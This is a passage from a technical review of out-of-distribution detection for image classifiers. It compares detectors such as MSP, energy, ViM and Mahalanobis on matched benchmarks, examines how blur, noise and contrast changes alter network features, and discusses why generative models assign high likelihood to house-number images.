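Yang and colleagues removed ambiguous classes in stages. They dropped every ImageNet-1K class along with its broader and narrower terms in WordNet. For example, they dropped "frozen dessert" because it includes ice cream, a training class. They also left out the "organism" branch because the hierarchy has gaps there ("herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but WordNet doesn't link the two). However, a few classes of people, such as nurses and astronauts, remain in the published list.

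Comparing each of the remaining 5,074 candidates with 1,000 training classes would have taken about five million checks, so Yang and colleagues kept only candidates that share a direct parent with a training class, as an oven does with a microwave. They compared these only with their siblings, which reduced the work to 13,831 pairs. Because a dog classifier may really be an animal classifier, they widened each training class to the broadest category that still separates it from the others, and removed new classes that fell inside any of these categories. Finally, they inspected the 1,000 images closest to ImageNet-1K in a ResNet-50's features and removed lookalikes, including "aqualung", because nearly all its pictures show scuba divers, which are a training class. The remaining 637 classes are mostly tools, household objects and food.

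This may not hold appearance constant. Rozumnyi and colleagues argue that images from outside ImageNet-1K's own pipeline may still carry a covariate shift that a detector can use. They instead use labelling errors within the ImageNet-1K validation set. An earlier re-annotation had left 2,597 of its 50,000 images without a class. Human annotators examined these using a language model's descriptions and reverse image search, and agreed that 655 show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel. The known and new images in this test went through the same collection process, though Rozumnyi and colleagues acknowledge that this does not remove every difference in appearance.

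Fi-ImageNet-1k has a different weakness. People once mistook each of its images for a training class, and more than half show a close relative of that class. Low AUROCs on it therefore reflect difficult objects as well as matched appearance, so comparing detectors on the same images is more informative than looking at the absolute values.

### Gains over MSP on images from the same source

The table gives each detector's lead over MSP in AUROC points, calculated from the two papers. The OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD columns are Yang and colleagues' averages over 13 convolutional networks. The other columns use Fi-ImageNet-1k with a ResNet-50 and with EVA02-L, a large vision transformer. The ASH row uses ASH-B results from Yang and colleagues and ASH-S results from Rozumnyi and colleagues.

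| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k, ResNet-50 | Fi-ImageNet-1k, EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP (its own AUROC) | 84.6 | 79.8 | 71.8 | 74.4 |
| Max-logit | +3.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −2.4 |
| Energy | +3.0 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −5.5 |
| ViM | +4.3 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +7.5 |
| ASH | +5.5 | −0.3 | −1.4 | −9.0 |
| ReAct | −1.9 | −16.4 | −17.3 | −4.0 |
| Mahalanobis | −8.6 | −15.0 | −10.3 | +8.9 |
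| KNN | −8.6 | −20.5 | −17.7 | +3.9 |

The ResNet-50 results on Fi-ImageNet-1k closely match those on ImageNet-OOD, although a different group chose the new images in a different way. Max-logit, energy and ViM score within half a point of MSP, while ReAct, Mahalanobis and KNN score far lower. This is good support for Yang and colleagues' finding that the newer detectors offer little benefit on such networks once the images come from the same source.

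The finding does not extend to EVA02-L, where the detectors that use distance beat MSP by 4 to 9 points on images from the same validation set. Appearance can't easily explain that gap. Prior exposure may be part of the explanation, because EVA02-L learned from ImageNet-21K labels before its final training on ImageNet-1K, so its features may already distinguish many of the "new" classes. Krumpl and colleagues raise the same objection to ImageNet-OOD, whose images all come from ImageNet-21K. In seven pairs of otherwise matched models, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that pre-training on ImageNet-21K reduced the best FPR95 by an average of 4.7 points. With DINOv3-7B, which was pre-trained without labels, ViM beat MSP by 4.1 points, but Mahalanobis trailed MSP by 4.5.

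Even for convolutional networks, it isn't certain that appearance accounts for the larger gains on OpenImage-O. Yang and colleagues looked at the dozen images per dataset on which the detectors disagreed most. Images that ViM scored low and MSP scored high tended to look like textures, and those that ASH-B scored low often contained text. OpenImage-O seemed to have more images in such unusual styles. Images picked this way can illustrate the explanation, but they don't show how much of the gains it accounts for.

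A rival explanation is that OpenImage-O's objects differ more in meaning from the training classes than those in ImageNet-OOD, which come largely from siblings of the training classes. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), which measures semantic and covariate distance separately, reports an AUROC for MSP of 68.0% on the whole of ImageNet-21K and 79.5% on the parts with larger semantic shift. Detectors therefore do respond to the object's class, although the parts with larger shift also contain fewer labelling errors. ODIN's AUROC rose from 74.1% to 84.9%, so its lead over MSP fell from 6.1 to 5.4 points. That lead did not grow with semantic distance, which counts against the rival explanation, at least for ODIN.

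Images from another collection don't always look different. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found a photograph that appears in both Places and ImageNet. It also set a similarity threshold that 95% of ImageNet images pass, and 93.7% to 99.3% of the images in traditional OOD sets passed it too. Such a similarity measure can miss small differences in sharpness or compression, so the overlap doesn't rule out the shortcuts that Yang and colleagues suspect. A direct test would take the same new classes, such as anvils and sitars, from both OpenImage-O's source and ImageNet-21K. If ViM outperformed MSP on the images from one source but not the other, the kind of object could not explain the difference.

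### Images at the same distance from the training data

Yang and colleagues' most direct test of the distance explanation compares stylised images of known classes with photographs of new classes that are equally far from the training data. To measure distance without the classifier under test, they used a different ResNet-50, which had learned without labels from PASS, a photograph collection intended as a replacement for ImageNet. For every image in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD, they found the distance to the closest ImageNet-1K image in this network's features. They then divided each dataset into 100 subsets of images at similar distances, computed the AUROC of each subset against ImageNet-1K, and fitted a straight line for each dataset and detector:

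$$\text{AUROC} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{distance}$$

A higher AUROC here means that the detector flags the subset more easily. AUROC rose with distance on both datasets. If distance were the whole explanation, the two datasets would also fall on the same line, but for energy, the 95% confidence interval for the intercept $\alpha$ was 0.850 to 0.874 on ImageNet-R and 0.755 to 0.779 on ImageNet-OOD. The intervals didn't overlap for ViM and ReAct either, but they did for MSP.

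With matching by distance, the midpoints of the two energy intervals are 9.5 AUROC points apart. Without matching, the gap is roughly 7 points. Energy's AUROC is 79.9% on ImageNet-OOD, and the bell-curve conversion used earlier gives about 87% for separating ImageNet-R from clean ImageNet-1K. Matching did not narrow the gap, although it should have if stylised images scored low merely because they were further from the training data. The comparison is only approximate, because the unmatched figures average 13 networks and the matched ones come from a single ResNet-50.

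Comparing intercepts can mislead, however. The intercept is the AUROC that the line predicts at a distance of zero, where an image would coincide with a training-class photograph in the PASS network's features. Unless the distances were centred first, no real subset lies there, and lines with different slopes can have different intercepts and still meet where the data are. Yang and colleagues' plots are a better check. Within the range shown, the confidence bands for the two datasets don't overlap for energy or ViM, overlap slightly for ReAct, and overlap substantially for MSP. The evidence for ReAct is therefore weaker than the intercepts suggest.

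A harder problem is that "the same distance" depends on the network used to measure it. An ImageNet-R image may be far from the training data because of its style, and an ImageNet-OOD image because of its object. The PASS network reduces both to a single number, which fixes how much a change of style counts relative to a change of object. A network that gave more weight to style would place the same paintings further away and pair them with more unusual objects, and the gap between the lines might then shrink or disappear. The test therefore shows that energy and ViM weigh style more heavily, relative to the object, than the PASS network does. It can't show that they respond more to style than to objects in absolute terms, because there is no neutral unit for comparing the two.

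ImageNet-R images differ from photographs in more than low-level statistics, which also limits how specific the conclusion can be. Repeating the analysis with several reference networks, and with distances computed directly from colour, contrast and frequency content, would show whether the result depends on how distance is measured.

A factorial experiment would avoid the need for a common distance. It would use photographs of known and new classes from one source, apply the same graded changes of contrast, sharpness or colour to both groups, and score every combination. The scores would show how a change in appearance affects each group, and how the groups differ at each level of appearance. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) already divides ImageNet itself into known and new classes to limit covariate shift. Lee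 and colleagues covered part of the design by corrupting both groups, but they used only the strongest corruption, and most of their new classes came from other collections.

### The zoomed ostrich

Yang and colleagues also changed the appearance of a single image without changing the object or the classifier's answer. They took an ImageNet-1K photograph of an ostrich that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with about 100% confidence. MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all scored it above more than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. When the photograph was zoomed, the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, but the photograph's rank among the ImageNet-OOD images fell by very different amounts depending on the detector.

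| Detector | Share of ImageNet-OOD images that the zoomed ostrich outranks |
|---|---|
| MSP | 95.3% |
| Energy | 83.7% |
| ViM | 61.6% |
| ReAct | 61.4% |

With a threshold strict enough to flag three quarters of the new-class images, ViM and ReAct would also flag the zoomed ostrich, while MSP and energy would accept it. The energy score fell almost entirely because the largest logit fell. This follows from the relation log MSP = max-logit − energy score. At a confidence of 98%, the energy score and the largest logit differ by only 0.02, and before the zoom they differed by even less. MSP barely changes when the largest logit falls, as long as the other logits remain well below it.

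The example rules out the explanation that altered images score low because the object has become unrecognisable. The change is also mild. Standard ImageNet training randomly crops and enlarges photographs, so the network has probably seen many enlarged photographs of birds.

But this is only one image, and it already outranked 99% of the others, so it had almost no room to rise. Zooming is also a poor test of low-level statistics, because it changes the size of the ostrich and the amount of visible background, and alters fine detail only through resampling. ViM may be responding to the unusual framing.

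An experiment to fill this gap would need a few thousand validation images with a wide range of initial scores. It would apply a zoom, a blur, a contrast change and a colour change separately to each image, adjusting their strengths so that each lowered the classifier's confidence by the same amount. If ViM's score fell further than MSP's under blur and contrast changes as well, framing could not be the only cause. The average drop would also show whether the ostrich is typical.

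### Networks that have not learned anything

In their last test, Yang and colleagues ran seven detectors on five untrained ResNet-50s with random weights. They argue that an untrained network has no in-distribution, so a well-behaved detector should separate any two sets of images only at chance level.

The detectors scored close to chance on ImageNet-OOD, but not on the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C. They marked blurred images as OOD and noisy images as in-distribution, meaning that noise raised the score above that of clean photographs. They also tended to mark renditions in ImageNet-R as in-distribution. The same pattern appeared on random versions of two other convolutional networks, DenseNet-121 and Wide ResNet-50, except for ViM on DenseNet-121.

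Yang and colleagues call this a failed sanity check, which is harsh, because any score that varies with the pixels will separate some pairs of datasets. Compressed file size, for example, would separate noisy photographs from blurred ones just as well, and nobody would call that a failure. The test does show that differences in pixel statistics alone can change these scores, without any learned features.

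The results for ImageNet-R suggest that the same sensitivity does not drive its scores after training. In random networks, renditions tend to score higher than ordinary photographs. In trained networks they score well below photographs, by roughly 1.3 to 1.7 standard deviations for MSP, energy and ViM on the earlier estimate. If trained detectors had inherited the random network's bias, renditions would look more familiar than photographs. Training must have overridden or reversed that bias, so the low scores of paintings and toys depend on something the network has learned. For blur, scores in random networks move in the direction expected after training, so an inherited sensitivity remains possible.

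The near-chance result on ImageNet-OOD also shows that the broad pixel statistics to which random filters respond barely distinguish ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-1K, although they clearly separate blurred and noisy images from clean ones. This is independent evidence that Yang and colleagues largely succeeded in matching appearance, and it partly answers the later criticism by Rozumnyi and colleagues. Random filters may still miss subtler traces of image processing that a trained network could detect.

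One could test how much of the initial sensitivity survives by saving a network at intervals during training and scoring the same clean, blurred, noisy and stylised images each time. At some point, the renditions must go from scoring higher than photographs to scoring lower. If this happens while the network is learning to recognise objects, and blurred images score low throughout, then stylised and blurred images get low scores for different reasons.

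## How does a change in low-level statistics reach a classifier's detector score?

A post-hoc detector computes its score from a trained network's features or logits, so a change in contrast or sharpness can affect the score only by changing what the network's layers compute. The evidence is much stronger for some steps in this process than for others.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The corruption changes contrast or frequency content, and early filters respond differently | Follows from how filters work |
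| Normalisation layers apply statistics fixed in training, so later layers receive activations on the wrong scale | Measured, with its effect on accuracy; the effect on detector scores is conjecture |
| The penultimate features change in length and direction | Measured, with exceptions |
| The changed features lower the score | Follows from each score's formula; how much of the observed drop it explains is conjecture |

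### Early filters and normalisation layers

A convolutional filter multiplies a small patch of pixels by fixed weights and adds up the products. Many first-layer filters respond to edges, and the simplest edge filter subtracts one pixel from its neighbour. At a boundary between grey levels of 80 and 120, its response is 40. Halving the contrast reduces the response to 20. Replacing each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours blurs the image, which spreads the boundary over three steps and reduces the largest response to 13.3. Noise increases the response in flat areas by creating differences between neighbouring pixels.

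A channel is the map of one filter's responses across the image. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe an image's style by the mean and standard deviation of each first-layer channel. They rely on earlier work, which found that these statistics correlate strongly with the type of image, while statistics from higher layers carry more information about the object.

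In most convolutional networks, batch normalisation then rescales each channel:

$$\hat{z} = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $z$ is an activation, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are constants learned in training. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the current batch of images. At test time the network uses fixed values from the training set instead, so that the output depends only on the individual image (*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, 2020).

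Suppose an edge channel had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4 in training. Leaving out $\gamma$ and $\beta$, normalisation turns an activation of 10 into (10 − 2) / 4 = 2. Halving the contrast halves the activation to 5, which the fixed statistics turn into (5 − 2) / 4 = 0.75. It also halves the channel's mean and standard deviation, to 1 and 2, so normalising with the new values would give (5 − 1) / 2 = 2, as before. The information is still there, but because the statistics are fixed, the next layer receives it on the wrong scale.

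In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) replaced a ResNet-50's training statistics with statistics from unlabelled corrupted images and left the weights unchanged. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%. The distance between the two sets of statistics correlated with the error rate, especially within a single family of corruptions such as noise or blur. The statistics differed most in early and late downsampling layers, which reduce the resolution of the network's feature maps, so the mismatch isn't confined to the first filters.

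All of this concerns accuracy, but the mismatch probably affects the detector's score too, because the detector uses the same activations. Showing that would require recomputing the scores with the new statistics.

However, fixed statistics can't be the only cause. Group normalisation computes its statistics from each image, which removes the mismatch by design. Schneider and colleagues measured mean corruption error, which expresses a network's errors relative to those of AlexNet, an older network. For a ResNet-50, it was 72.4% with group normalisation, 76.7% with ordinary batch normalisation and 62.2% with batch normalisation using updated statistics. Vision transformers usually have no fixed statistics either, yet corruption reduced ViM's performance on Swin-T to below chance in the CIFAR-100 tests by Lee and colleagues.

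The effect of updating the statistics also depends on the training data. It reduced the corruption error of a ResNeXt-101, another convolutional network, by 9.9 points when the network was trained only on ImageNet. When the same architecture was pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the error changed by only 0.1 points. Training on more varied images may keep the network's activations in a normal range under corruption, or it may make the later layers more tolerant of the mismatch.

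### The length and direction of the features

The clearest evidence on later layers comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They rotated handwritten digits and added noise to CIFAR-10 images by increasing amounts, then measured the squared length of the signal at each layer relative to its length for training images. In the later layers, the signal shrank as the distortion grew, and it shrank further with each layer. The same happened in a ResNet-50 given ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. On the digits and CIFAR-10, networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation and no normalisation showed similar trends, which is another reason to think that fixed statistics explain only part of the effect.

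Kang and colleagues trace the shrinkage to a change of direction. A trained weight matrix responds strongly to relatively few directions, and the features of training images lie mostly along them. To measure this, they projected the features $\phi$ onto the matrix's strongest directions $V$ and computed the share that remained:

$$\frac{\lVert \phi^{\top} V V^{\top} \rVert^2}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}$$

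This share fell as the distortion grew. Features outside these directions produce a weaker signal in the next layer, so after several layers the output depends mostly on the constants each layer adds. The prediction drifts towards the best guess possible without looking at the image, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in the training data. With 1,000 equally common classes, that is a probability of 0.001 for each.

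There are other reasons to expect unfamiliar images to have short feature vectors. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) points out that the classification loss lengthens the feature vectors of training images, because the logits are products of features and weights. It also cites face-recognition work in which feature vector length reflected photograph quality. In *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) observed that the features of OOD images concentrate around a single point, which fits the idea of a drift towards a constant.

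Features tend to shrink, but not always. In a network that predicts a person's age from a photograph, Kang and colleagues found that blur shortened the features of one layer, while impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, lengthened them. The predicted ages also rose with the noise. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles, so noise would look like strong evidence of age. A corruption that imitates a useful cue can therefore strengthen the signal. Adversarial changes, which are small alterations computed to mislead the network, can also strengthen it, and they lengthened the features of digits at every layer.

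Most detectors use these activations only after they have been averaged. A typical network averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over all positions, and these averages form the penultimate features. Averaging can hide a sharp peak, since activations of 0, 0, 0 and 8 at four positions have the same average as 2, 2, 2 and 2. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, compared CIFAR-10 with Textures in a ResNet-18 and found that the two datasets differed more in each channel's maximum than in its average. With Swin-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1K, adding each channel's standard deviation to the features reduced KNN's average FPR95 on five far-OOD sets from 69.1% to 37.2%.

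Averaging removes some local differences before the usual scores are computed. Restoring these differences could make a detector more sensitive to noise and blur, since both also change a channel's peaks and spread. The improvement on new classes doesn't show whether this happens, because datasets such as Textures also differ from the training images in low-level statistics.

### How the same change affects different scores

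Suppose a corruption shortens the feature vector to 70% of its length without changing its direction. If we ignore the last layer's bias terms, every logit also shrinks to 70% of its value, so logits of (10, 2, 1) become (7, 1.4, 0.7). The energy score falls by about 30%, from 10.0 to 7.0, while MSP only falls from 0.9995 to 0.994. A score based on the size of the logits can therefore fall substantially while the predicted class stays the same and its probability barely changes.

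The percentages exaggerate the contrast because detection depends only on how images rank. The probability left for the other classes has risen from 0.05% to 0.55%, a twelvefold increase. If many clean images have an MSP between this image's old and new values, the small change moves it below all of them. MSP also falls noticeably when the logits start closer together. For example, scaling (3, 2, 1) by 0.7 reduces it from 0.665 to 0.574. Comparing the sensitivity of two detectors therefore requires comparing changes of rank, as in the ostrich example.

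ViM subtracts a residual scaled to match the largest logit, so a typical training image scores near zero. The table shows the effect of changing such an image's logits and residual separately.

| Change | Scaled residual | MSP | Energy | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.9995 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Logits and residual both shrink to 70% | 7 | 0.994 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Only the logits shrink to 70% | 10 | 0.994 | 7.0 | −3.0 |
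| Only the residual grows, by 20% | 12 | 0.9995 | 10.0 | −2.0 |

Pure shrinkage hardly affects ViM for this image, because the two terms cancel. ViM falls when the features turn away from the directions in which training images vary, even if the logits stay the same. Kang and colleagues found that features move out of the directions favoured by the weights, which would produce a pattern like that in the third row. The match is indirect because ViM's directions come from the training features, not the weights, but the two sets overlapped considerably in the networks Kang and colleagues studied.

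The Mahalanobis score divides each squared deviation by the variance of the training features in that direction, so a small shift along a low-variance direction can add more to the squared distance than a large shift along a high-variance one. For an image that starts at its class average, a shift of 0.5 along a direction with a variance of 0.01 adds 0.25 / 0.01 = 25, while a shift of 2 along a direction with a variance of 4 adds only 4 / 4 = 1.

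In a network with 2,048 features that follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared distance of clean images from their class average has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 2048} = 64$. A shift in one direction that adds 25 to the squared distance therefore raises it by only 0.4 of its standard deviations. But a corruption that shifts the features by 0.3 standard deviations in every direction adds 0.09 × 2,048 = 184, or nearly three standard deviations of the squared distance. Small shifts in every direction can thus make an image look very unusual overall. It is a conjecture that real corruptions work this way, which one could test by splitting the feature shift caused by each corruption into these directions and adding up the contributions.

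The length of the feature vector can also affect the score. On SwinV2-B, another vision transformer, *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that images with longer feature vectors tend to get larger Mahalanobis distances, whether their classes are known or new. Shortening the feature vectors of new-class images made them harder to detect as new. A corruption that shortens the feature vector could therefore make an image look more familiar. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) describes the opposite error, in which a detector flags a perfect image of a cat because its feature vector is unusually long.

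This suggests a partial explanation for the reversed rankings that Lee and colleagues found when they corrupted both known and new classes. If corrupted images of known classes still have longer feature vectors than those of new classes, the Mahalanobis score will place them further from the training data. The score partly recovers when all vectors are rescaled to the same length, which fits this explanation. But the correlation between length and distance comes from a different type of network. A direct test would compare the feature lengths of the two corrupted groups.

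Shrinking the whole feature vector leaves KNN's score unchanged, because the score depends only on the vector's direction. If the relevant training neighbour lies at an angle of 30 degrees, the distance is 0.52. Adding a component half as long as the original vector, at right angles to all the stored vectors, raises the distance to 0.67. If the original part also shrinks to 70% of its length, the distance rises to 0.77, because the added component makes up more of the vector. A loss of signal can therefore lower KNN's score if another part of the features does not shrink with it.

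### Which layers does a corruption affect?

In Lee and colleagues' experiments with Textures as the new classes, noise harmed DART more in the later layers and motion blur harmed it more in the earlier ones. The same pattern appeared with LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, under Gaussian noise and defocus blur. The noise results are surprising because a change in fine detail might be expected to do its damage in the early layers, where filters respond to edges and textures.

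A possible reason is that noise raises the early responses of all images by a similar amount, which leaves the gap between the groups intact. Later layers need to combine these responses into parts of objects, and the noise disrupts this. Blur removes the fine texture that distinguishes the two groups early on but leaves outlines that later layers can use. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation, though they argue more generally that elastic distortion, which bends the image locally, mainly affects high-level features because it changes shapes.

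These results measure how well DART separates two corrupted groups at each layer, not how far corruption moves either group from its clean position. Both groups could move far together and still be separable, and a detector with a fixed threshold would then flag them all. The network was also trained with AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of each image, so an ordinary network might show a different pattern. Schneider and colleagues found that activation statistics shift at both ends of the network, which is another reason not to assume that low-level changes stay in the low layers.

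### Reliance on texture and frequency

A corruption affects the detector score more if it changes something the network relies on. One way to describe the change is to split the image into waves of different frequencies, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks and troughs). The alignment of the phases carries much of the information about edges and outlines. Reducing contrast multiplies every amplitude by the same factor, except the one for average brightness. Gaussian blur reduces the amplitudes of high frequencies most. Neither changes the phases, apart from rounding and effects at the image border. Noise changes both amplitude and phase.

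Cheng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Early High-Frequency Injection for Geometry-Sensitive OOD Detection*, examined which frequencies distinguish known from new classes. They split images into frequency bands, passed each band separately through a trained network, and compared the features of CIFAR-100 images with those of several new-class sets. Their measure is the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

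$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(o,o')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,o)]$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are features of known-class images, $o$ and $o'$ are features of new-class images, and $k$ measures similarity. The value is large when features resemble others from their own group more than those from the other group. Middle and high frequencies gave larger values than low ones under four training methods, including ordinary classification.

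This suggests that fine detail helps to separate the groups, so blur should weaken detection. But an image with only its high frequencies does not look like a photograph, and a network may process the same detail differently when the rest of the image is present. Cheng and colleagues say that the measurements do not establish a causal mechanism. The new-class sets also include house numbers, textures and scenes from other collections, whose high frequencies may differ from CIFAR-100's because of how the images were photographed, resized or compressed.

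In a further experiment, Cheng and colleagues changed the input itself by adding a fourth channel containing the fine detail left after subtracting a smoothed copy of the image. They trained the network in the same way as before. On CIFAR-100, the average distance of known-class images from their class centre fell by 20.9%, and the Mahalanobis scores of known and new images overlapped less. An empty fourth channel made the classes even more compact but separated known from new images much worse, so the benefit came from what the channel contained. The method did less well on Places, a set of scenes, so fine detail isn't equally useful for every kind of new class.

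Some classifiers, however, rely more on low frequencies than on fine detail. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tasks in which texture matters more than an object's outline, such as recognising tissue under a microscope, fabrics and types of ground. They trained networks from scratch, then removed one group of frequencies at a time from the test images and measured the loss of accuracy. The networks depended mostly on a few low frequencies, which Şirin and colleagues associate with shading and camera effects, although higher frequencies were more informative. Removing low frequencies from both training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10%.

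Mild fog, which mainly changes low frequencies, reduced the accuracy of these networks by as much as 70%, while mild Gaussian blur hardly affected it. On CIFAR-10, where the networks used a more balanced range of frequencies, accuracy under fog stayed close to accuracy on clean images. Şirin and colleagues did not test detectors, but if MSP tracks the classifier's accuracy, it should fall sharply under fog and barely under blur in a tissue classifier. A distance-based score might not follow this pattern, because blur could move the features in a direction that does not affect the predicted class.

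Some evidence on texture also comes from ordinary object recognition. Schneider and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which a program has replaced the original textures with those of paintings. Without updated statistics, this network classified 45.2% of ImageNet-C correctly, six points more than the ordinary network, which suggests that the ordinary network relies on textures that corruptions destroy. Updating both networks' statistics shrank the lead to 2.4 points. Correcting scale therefore provides much of the same benefit as stylised training.

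### The lost-evidence explanation

A corrupted image may also get a low score because its subject is harder to identify. Heavy blur, for example, can remove the markings that distinguish two breeds of dog. Even an ideal classifier would then divide its probability between the breeds, and a lower MSP would be correct. On this account, the detector responds to the loss of evidence about the subject rather than to the change in appearance itself.

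Accuracy figures give this explanation considerable support. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies about 61% of ImageNet-C images, so low confidence in most of them is justified. But updating the normalisation statistics raised accuracy by 11.5 points without changing the pixels or the weights. For at least that share of the images, the evidence was still present, and the errors came from the network's failure to use it.

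Kang and colleagues found that a classifier's output drifts towards the class frequencies as images become less familiar, which fits both explanations. Justified uncertainty would make the output more cautious in this way. But the mechanism they propose depends on how well the features line up with the weights, not on how much evidence remains in the image, and the features of a perfectly clear sketch of a dog could line up badly.

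Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, describe a related distinction mathematically. A small change $\delta$ to an input $x$ changes a model's output $f$ by approximately

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx \nabla f(x)^{\top}\delta$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ shows which directions the output is sensitive to. A change at right angles to it barely affects the output, however unusual it makes the input. When Kozyra and Reinert moved the data in different directions in a simple example, the prediction error varied strongly with the direction, while a score based only on the inputs' probability under the training distribution stayed nearly constant. A detector that measures distance from the training data could likewise react to changes that are irrelevant to the classifier. But sensitivity alone doesn't justify the uncertainty, because a classifier can also be sensitive to shading or noise unrelated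 to the class.

Known and new classes remained separable in RegNetY-16GF's features, so lost evidence probably does not explain the reversed rankings of ViM, KNN and the Mahalanobis score on that network. MSP's smaller fall in the same test could reflect a loss of evidence, the network's failure to use it, or both.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

A detector's score alone is a poor guide to what caused it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several types of OOD images on networks trained on CIFAR-10. Mahalanobis, energy and SHE scores separated most of them from familiar images, but the scores of different types overlapped heavily, and using the scores to identify the type was much less accurate. Telling possible causes apart therefore requires controlled changes to the same images.

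The most direct experiment would compare images before and after corruption, using only pairs that the classifier labels correctly both times and with the same MSP. Because log MSP equals max-logit minus the energy score, any fall in the energy score at a constant MSP is a fall in the overall level of the logits. That level doesn't affect the probability of any class, so lost evidence about the class could not explain the fall. Without matching on MSP, the experiment would be less conclusive, since a classifier can lose a good deal of evidence and still give the right answer. The zoomed ostrich comes close to meeting these conditions, but it is a single image.

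Reversible changes to an image offer another way to test whether a score falls because information is lost. Reducing contrast loses information only through rounding, and swapping two colour channels loses none. If such changes lower a score as much as a blur that causes a similar shift in early activations, lost information cannot be the reason for their effect. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) offers a hint from classification. One version of its method, which adjusts a network's activations, strongly improved accuracy on some corruptions of CIFAR-10, including altered contrast, but reduced it on others. The altered-contrast images evidently still held some class evidence in a form that the unadjusted network could not use.

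Corruptions that raise a score would be harder still to reconcile with lost evidence. For an ideal classifier, the average top probability equals its accuracy, and no processing of an image can increase the accuracy of a classifier that already uses all the information in it:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_y p(y \mid T(x))\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\max_y p(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the corruption. If noise raised a trained network's average MSP, the increase would have to come from how the network responds to noise. The age-prediction network produced longer features under impulse noise, which shows that such responses can occur after training, though that network was not a classifier.

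Swapping amplitudes between images would test the role of frequency content more specifically. One could combine the phase of a dog photograph with the amplitudes of another photograph, and keep only the images in which people still easily recognise the dog. A lower detector score on these images would suggest that the altered amplitudes caused the drop. Repeating the comparison with updated normalisation statistics would then show how much of the drop comes from the mismatch of scale and how much remains in the features after the mismatch is corrected.

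## What do generative models show about low-level statistics and detection?

A classifier learns to tell classes apart, so its scores respond to sharpness or contrast only indirectly. A generative model learns the distribution of the training images, usually without labels, and assigns each new image $x$ a probability density, or likelihood, $p(x)$. A detector can use $\log p(x)$ as its score and flag low values, since an image unlike the training data should have a low density. In practice, the density often depends more on how smooth an image is than on what it shows.

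Researchers usually divide the logarithm by the number of pixel values $d$, which is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for a small colour image:

$$\ell(x) = \frac{1}{d}\log_2 p(x)$$

The negative of $\ell(x)$ is called "bits per dimension". An ideal compression program based on the model would need roughly this many bits per pixel value to store the image, so a more likely image needs fewer bits.

### House numbers that score above the training data

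Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained the generative model Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow used 3.464 bits per dimension to encode unseen CIFAR-10 photographs, but only 2.389 for SVHN house numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Glow therefore gave a typical house number a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical photograph from its training distribution.

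The same reversal occurred with two other kinds of generative model, and with handwritten digits when the training images showed clothing. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models did not remove it. But a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers. House numbers therefore seem to have some property that raises their likelihood whether or not the model was trained on them. Images of a single colour have even more of this property, needing just 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

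Glow is a normalising flow, which means that it turns each image into a list of 3,072 latent numbers $z = f(x)$ by a reversible calculation. Training pushes the latent numbers of the training images towards a standard Gaussian distribution. The likelihood then has two parts:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The second part, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. It seemed to cause the reversal at first, so Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow in which the volume term is the same for every image. House numbers still had the higher likelihood. For this constant-volume flow, they approximated the gap with a second-order expansion around the average image, which is similar for the two datasets:

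$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR}}[\log p] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{c}\alpha_c^2\left(V_c^{\text{CIFAR}} - V_c^{\text{SVHN}}\right)$$

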